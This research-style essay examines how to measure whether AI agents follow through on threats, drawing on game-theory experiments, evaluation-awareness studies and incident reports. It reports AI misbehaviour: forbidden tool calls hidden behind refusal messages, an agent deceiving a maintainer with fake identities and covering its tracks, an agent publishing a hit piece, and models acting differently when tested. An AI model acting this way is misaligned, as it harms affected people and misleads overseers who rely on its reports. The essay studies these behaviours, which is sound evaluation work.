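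The table also suggests a risk in training models to do what they say they will do. Models should keep their promises, but a model that learned to follow through as a general rule might start carrying out threats that would otherwise have been bluffs. The training would therefore also have to reduce the number of threats. Repeated dealings could also lead an agent to carry out more of its threats, since an agent with a reputation to protect has a reason to follow through on threats as well as promises.

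A threat also contains a promise, in this case that the buyer will keep ordering if it gets the discount. The buyer loses nothing by keeping that promise, because cancelling would still cost it 1 after it has the discount. We can't infer much from the dinner results about whether the buyer would keep it.

Llama's behaviour with copies of itself is closer to bluffing. The agents announced an order that would have left each of the others 1.2 worse off, then followed their private plan not to place it. The announcements weren't threats, because the agents made no demand and the harm wasn't conditional. The incentive was also the reverse of the one in the valve game, since the agents gave up a gain of 3.8 by not placing the order.

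### Rejecting unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a responder can accept or reject a proposer's split of some money, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Rejections are therefore evidence about whether a responder will give up money to harm someone else. A responder that rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer. Human studies cited in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) found that people are less likely to accept offers below $3 out of $10, apparently because they want to punish the proposer.

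In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested models as both proposers and responders, varying the amount of money and whether the other player was a human or an AI. Choices differed between models but were predictable given the stakes and the type of opponent. BFI's summary of the research, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), describes one mode of behaviour in which a model accepts even minimal offers and another in which it rejects low ones, much as people do.

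A model that rejects low offers is willing to give up its own share to hurt another player, at least in this setting. This makes it more plausible that it would carry out a threat even when doing so would also hurt itself. But a responder in the ordinary game makes no threat, so rejecting an offer is closer to harming someone without warning. The responder is also reacting to an unfair offer, whereas a supplier that declines to cut its price may have done nothing unfair.

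The game would be more useful for testing threats if, in some runs, the responder could send a message before the proposer makes an offer. A model might say that it will reject anything below $4, and the tester would then offer $3. If the model rejected $3 in 50 per cent of the runs where it had made this threat and 20 per cent of the runs where it couldn't send a message, the threat would probably account for much of the difference.

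The amount of money at stake can change whether a model rejects an unfair offer. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), models in the responder's role were sometimes willing to accept large sums immediately even when the split was unfair. Human rejections also fall close to zero as the amount increases. A model that turns down $2 out of $10 might therefore accept $200,000 out of $1 million, although both are a fifth of the total.

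A model may also give the textbook answer to a famous game without having a general tendency that would carry over to buying valves. In the same study, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. GPT-4 played sensibly in the standard version but didn't fully adapt when the researchers added a turn that swapped the roles of proposer and responder.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared models' offers in the ultimatum game, where the other player can punish a low offer by rejecting it, with their offers in the dictator game, where the other player must accept. Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game. The other five seem to have given little weight to the risk of rejection, and might also underestimate the risk of refusing a real threat.

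A model may behave consistently without having the trait its behaviour suggests. Araujo and Uhlig found that some models gave away well over half the money, and that these seemingly altruistic offers reflected the risk that the other player would refuse. A model that is generous for this reason might stop being generous once nobody can punish it.

### Retaliation in repeated games

Models can also punish one another over several rounds. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 stopped cooperating permanently after a single bad experience. This may not reflect a tendency to carry out threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind, refusing to cooperate earns more in any single round whatever the other player does, so a player that retaliates this way may just be taking the higher payoff. To measure whether an agent will retaliate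 to its own detriment, the tester needs a game where punishing lowers the agent's payoff in that round, as cancelling does in the valve game.

The last round is especially informative because no one can reward or punish a player's choice afterwards. In one large set of finitely repeated games, Anthropic's leading models cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round, where backward induction predicts no cooperation. Google's newest models cooperated until punishment was no longer possible, then always defected. A test that stopped early would not show this difference.

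We can't tell from these results which models would still carry out threats in the last round, because a model could cooperate to the end and also be unwilling to harm anyone.

### Agents told to follow through

Kulshreshtha and colleagues had four agents share resources such as a fishery, and instructed one of them to make threats. They wrote the threat into its prompt, which said that the agent would take 25 units every month and that if anyone opposed this, it would use up everything that was left. They also told the agent to make its threats believable, carry them out and never negotiate.

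The researchers measured the effect with a score from 0 to 100 that combined how long the resource lasted, how often it survived all 12 rounds, how much the agents collected, how equally they shared it and how rarely they took too much. In the fishing version, the score fell from 100 when all the agents cooperated to 20 when one made threats. It fell by about 85 per cent in the versions about grazing sheep and limiting pollution.

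This is evidence that such an agent can ruin a group, but it doesn't show how the model tends to behave without a script. It also doesn't separate the effect of the threats from the effect of overfishing. The agent took 25 units each month whether or not anyone objected, and an openly greedy agent that made no threats destroyed the fishery even faster. A useful control would be an agent that took the same amount without saying anything.

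Another of their scripted agents made a properly conditional threat. In one sample plan, it warned that if anyone took more than 8 units, it would take 40 every turn from then on. It took 8 or fewer until another agent took 15, then carried out its threat. Of the six kinds of uncooperative agent, this one did the least damage to the group's stability, because it acted only when others overused the resource. Two agents with equally high follow-through rates can therefore have very different effects, depending on what they demand.

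### Stable profiles and changing situations

Some evidence suggests that models have lasting strategic tendencies. Across 38 standard games, 25 models from seven developers behaved similarly in competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was the best predictor of how often it cooperated. Models from different developers also behaved very differently in the tests where one AI agent pressured another. Models probably also differ in how often they carry out their threats.

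These profiles can change quickly between versions, however. Over four generations, cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The follow-through rate of last year's model may therefore not predict that of this year's model from the same company. Cooperating is also different from carrying out threats, so developers might rank differently on follow-through.

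Bluffing also seems to depend on the situation, because a single version of a model can behave very differently from one situation to another. Llama broke almost all of its announcements about dinner but few about fishing, and GPT-5.2 went from avoiding nuclear weapons to using them when its games had deadlines. We would expect some of this variation even from a perfectly consistent agent. In the earlier model of uncommitted buyers, the best rate of bluffing depended on the stakes and on how many other agents were committed, so a skilled bluffer would change its rate whenever these changed.

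The two views are compatible if a model follows a stable rule that produces different rates of follow-through in different settings. Suppose a buying agent cancels after a refusal whenever it expects at least five more deals, and never otherwise. Under this same rule, its follow-through rate would be 100 per cent in a long series and zero in a one-off purchase. Araujo and Uhlig's finding that choices were predictable from the stakes and the opponent is consistent with this explanation. The evidence from the six announcement games supports it less well, because nobody has yet found a simple rule that explains why Llama's announcements about fish were so honest.

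A tester can look for a rule that describes the model's behaviour by varying one condition at a time and checking whether the results predict what the model does in new cases. If the agent cancels in 80 per cent of runs when cancelling costs 1, 50 per cent when it costs 5 and 10 per cent when it costs 20, we would expect a rate between 10 and 50 per cent at a cost of 10. A rate of 90 per cent would mean the tester had misunderstood what determines the agent's choice.

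### What to report about a model

A single average can hide most of this variation between situations. In the earlier hypothetical test, an agent cancelled in 60 per cent of runs when more suppliers were watching and in 15 per cent when this was the last purchase. Its average is 37.5 per cent if the test has equal numbers of each, but 19.5 per cent if nine-tenths of the runs are last purchases. The tester's choice of runs would cut the score almost in half, even though the agent behaved the same way in each situation.

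A report on one model should therefore give the exact version and state four conditions beside each follow-through rate:

- **The game.** What the agent demanded, what it could do after a refusal, and whether it chose to make the threat or the tester supplied it.
- **The stakes.** What each side would lose if the agent carried out the threat, and what the target would lose by giving in.
- **The horizon.** How many further dealings the agent expected, whether it faced a deadline, and who would learn what it did.
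- **The counterpart.** Whether the target was a human, a fixed script or another model, and what the agent knew about it.

A result might read: "This version cancelled after 12 of 80 refusals in its last purchase from a scripted AI supplier. Cancelling cost it a tenth of its budget and cost the supplier half its sales." A supplier that expects to deal with the same buyer every month would know not to rely on that figure, because it was measured in a last purchase.

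## Whether follow-through in a test predicts follow-through in real use

A supplier in exactly this situation could still doubt the figure, because no real company lost an order in the test. When the simulated agent cancelled, it wrote a line of text and the software changed an entry in an invented order book. The agent may have been playing a part, writing the ending it had learned from many stories about hard bargaining, in which a buyer who threatens to walk away often does. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) similarly attributes misbehaviour in safety tests to models performing for researchers.

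The agent may also have recognised that it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognise tests, suggests that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The first would make the measured follow-through rate too low and the second would make it too high, so a reader who doubts the rate may not know which way to correct it.

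When an LLM agent cancels an order, it produces only text, whether the purchasing system is real or simulated. It writes the same function name and order number in both cases, and only what the software does with them differs. If the model can't tell which system it is using, it has no basis for acting differently. A tool call that the model has reason to think will work is therefore much better evidence than a sentence about what it would do. This argument doesn't cover models that can tell a simulated system from a real one.

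Even for those models, comparisons within a test may be more reliable than the rates themselves. In an earlier example, an agent cancelled in 60 per cent of runs when more suppliers were watching and 15 per cent when this was the last purchase. Suspicion can't have halved both rates, because the true rates would then be 120 and 30 per cent, and a rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

Suspicion may have had a smaller effect. If it had cut both rates by a quarter, the true rates would be 80 and 20 per cent, and reputation would still make a fourfold difference.

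This defence fails if the model is more likely to suspect a test in one version than in the other. A prompt saying that this is the company's last purchase and that nobody else will learn of it sounds contrived. If suspicion makes the model more cautious, it might cancel less often in that version for that reason alone.

### Refusing in words while making the call

The most detailed evidence on whether models' words match their tool calls comes from a test using requests for confidential data. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models simulated jobs in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each model had four or five working but fake tools, such as one for looking up patient records. Users asked for data that the model should not fetch, often using a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round safety training. The operator's instructions were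 neutral, contained a safety reminder, or urged the model to use its tools.

Cartagena and Teixeira analysed 13,533 of these runs, and another 3,887 in which the user asked only for permitted data. They recorded a gap when a model made a forbidden call but, in its final message, refused the request and revealed no personal data. The table covers the forbidden requests.

| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: safety reminder | No forbidden call: tools encouraged | Gap: neutral | Gap: safety reminder | Gap: tools encouraged |
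|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79 per cent). The rate was 7 per cent for Claude and between 34 and 53 per cent for the other four models. Claude's rate was low partly because it often made no tool calls at all, as in 74 per cent of runs with neutral instructions.

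The models made the forbidden call before writing the final message, whereas a threat comes before the action it announces. These figures therefore don't show that models announce one thing and then do another. A model could have fetched the records, realised what they were and declined to pass them on.

Some of the refusals may also have been accurate reports that a call had been blocked. Software blocked forbidden calls in a third of the runs, and a model that wrote "I cannot provide this data" after being denied the data would count as refusing. The 79 per cent figure includes such runs. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 gaps in total, but only 511 came from runs without blocking, so the rate of gaps was about twice as high in runs with blocking.

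In the remaining cases, the messages understated what the models had done, which could still mislead anyone who monitors an agent by reading its messages. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive details with placeholders in its message but put the real values into its tool calls. A buying agent could likewise tell a supplier that it values their partnership while cancelling its orders. Threats can instead overstate what an agent will do, as when it threatens to cancel and keeps ordering.

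In one run, Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help, but then tried to read four sets of credentials. It reasoned that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. A buying agent might similarly carry out a threat because it expects a manager to step in if it goes too far. It could then follow through equally often in a test and in real use, but the damage would depend on whether anyone stepped in.

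Earlier work, which did not use tools, found mismatches between models' stated views and their chosen actions. In *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,225 pairs of multiple-choice questions. One question in a pair might ask whether children should learn to compete or cooperate, and the other might ask the model, as a summer camp counsellor, to choose between a competitive obstacle course and a team challenge. Random answers would match half the time. Ten of the 12 models gave mismatched answers to at least a third of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with mismatched answers to 24 per cent.

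The "deeds" in that study were also just answers, and the models are now old. The more useful result for threats is that when Xu and colleagues trained models to change only their stated views or only their choices, the effect on the other was weak and unpredictable. So a developer that trains a model to stop writing threats can't assume it has changed how the model acts when someone refuses its demand.

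How well a test predicts real use also depends on the operator's instructions. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73 per cent of runs with the safety reminder but only 16 per cent when the instructions encouraged tool use. If follow-through is as sensitive to instructions, a rate measured under a tester's neutral prompt would poorly predict how often a company's buying agent carries out its threats when told to be aggressive.

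### How well models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured it at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by asking GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each kind of ordinary test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often simple, such as an exam-style question.

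A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. In the same study, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an ongoing test of its alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of test runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

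Anthropic has tried to find out how far its models' good behaviour depends on recognising a test by altering their internal activity. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, internal patterns linked to fake or suspicious content became active when Sonnet 4.5 read emails designed to lead it into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed such patterns, the model misbehaved more in some cases but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore seems to account for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, but not all of it.

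The effect was modest in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing its awareness of being tested made it somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere, according to an Anthropic finding quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But this awareness may be growing, as Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors.

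Other developers' models vary too. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. Telling them that someone might be monitoring them increased how often they followed the rule by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

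Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respected warnings when working as coding agents, and compared the results with similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

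The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded in 22.8 per cent, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the test to real cases only approximately.

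A test of threats could go wrong in the same way. An agent that thinks the tester is grading its toughness as a negotiator may carry out its threat to get a good score, while one that suspects a test of coercion may back down. A tester can look for such guesses in the agent's reasoning and calculate the follow-through rate separately for each guess. But the agent forms its own guess, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing the blackmail runs that Opus 4 called real with those it called tests.

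Models also mistake real use for a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study of nine models, all of which guessed "test" too often. An agent that makes this mistake could do serious harm while believing that nobody will be hurt.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test acted against people outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

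In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but it also broke the rules in runs where the prompt was correct.

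AISI describes pressure and deception, but doesn't report that the agent threatened to harm the maintainer unless the code was approved. So although there was a refusal, there was apparently no threat for the agent to carry out. AISI doesn't describe any retaliation either. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Announcing the harm beforehand would have defeated the agent's purpose, since the code could only do damage if people thought it was safe.

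AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. The maintainer was at risk whatever the agent believed, but if it thought its actions were part of the exercise, its behaviour may reveal little about how it would treat people it knew to be real.

### An attack after a rejected contribution

The personal attack on matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 happened in ordinary use. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to the library's code, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had already written about him (Willison, 2026). The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it.

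None of these accounts mentions a threat before the post either, so this appears to be unannounced harm. It would have been an executed threat if the agent had first written that it would attack him publicly unless he accepted the code. The post may still have worked like a threat to other maintainers, who could now expect similar treatment if they rejected an agent's work.

It is uncertain how much of this a human directed. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and often answered its questions by telling it to respond however it wanted. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to act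 more professionally.

The agent's configuration file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He points out that the operator's account can't be verified and that nobody has published logs of what the agent did outside GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

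Neither event would change a count of threats or a follow-through rate. A tester could have found this kind of behaviour only by looking for harm directly, for example in the control runs where an agent can't send messages.

### Matching test records with real ones

The most promising way to check a test is to compare its results with records of the same model in real use. Williams and colleagues used a version of this method for other kinds of misbehaviour. They took real conversations with an older model, deleted everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in real use, then checked the forecast against real conversations after the model's release.

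Their results suggest that relative differences in ordinary tests can be an unreliable guide to real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between model versions, a standard set of difficult prompts predicted the direction of change 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The simulated conversations predicted it 92 per cent of the time. Differences between two conditions for one model might carry over to real use more reliably than differences between versions.

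The method also made large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Overall, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

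Simulated tools can be made convincing, at least for coding. In a separate experiment, a second model invented the results of the agent's tool calls, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real record with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated record 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 per cent when the second model had none of these resources.

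To check whether a test predicts real conduct, an operator could collect every real case in which a deployed agent made a threat and the target refused, and record what the agent did over the next 30 days. A tester would then rerun each case from the refusal onwards, using the same model version and simulated tools. Suppose the agents carried out 40 per cent of the threats in the real cases. If they also carried out about 40 per cent in the reruns, the simulation would predict real conduct well in those cases. If they carried out only 10 per cent, something about the simulation would be changing their behaviour.

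The rerun and real-use rates come from the same threats, so the comparison isn't biased by real targets choosing which ones to refuse. The tester could then run the invented valve scenario with similar stakes, deadlines and counterparts. If the reruns matched real use but the valve test didn't, the scenario would be the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measures how much a safety score differs between matched contexts, but not in which direction. A supplier would need to know the direction too, because a test that understates follow-through is more dangerous to rely on than one that overstates it.

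The records would have to cover tool calls as well as messages, so the tester could also compare how often agents do harm without announcing it first. They would also have to identify the model behind each action, which might be impossible for an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched between models from several companies.

The comparison would also need a lot of data. If agents made threats in one of every 10,000 conversations and targets refused to comply with half of them, 1.3 million conversations, about as many as Williams and colleagues analysed, would contain 65 refused threats. The margin of error on a follow-through rate near 50 per cent would be about 12 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many conversations, or about 5.2 million. Only developers and large operators hold records on that scale. Williams and colleagues got weaker but informative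 forecasts from a public collection of chats, but they did not check whether public data would work for agents that use tools.
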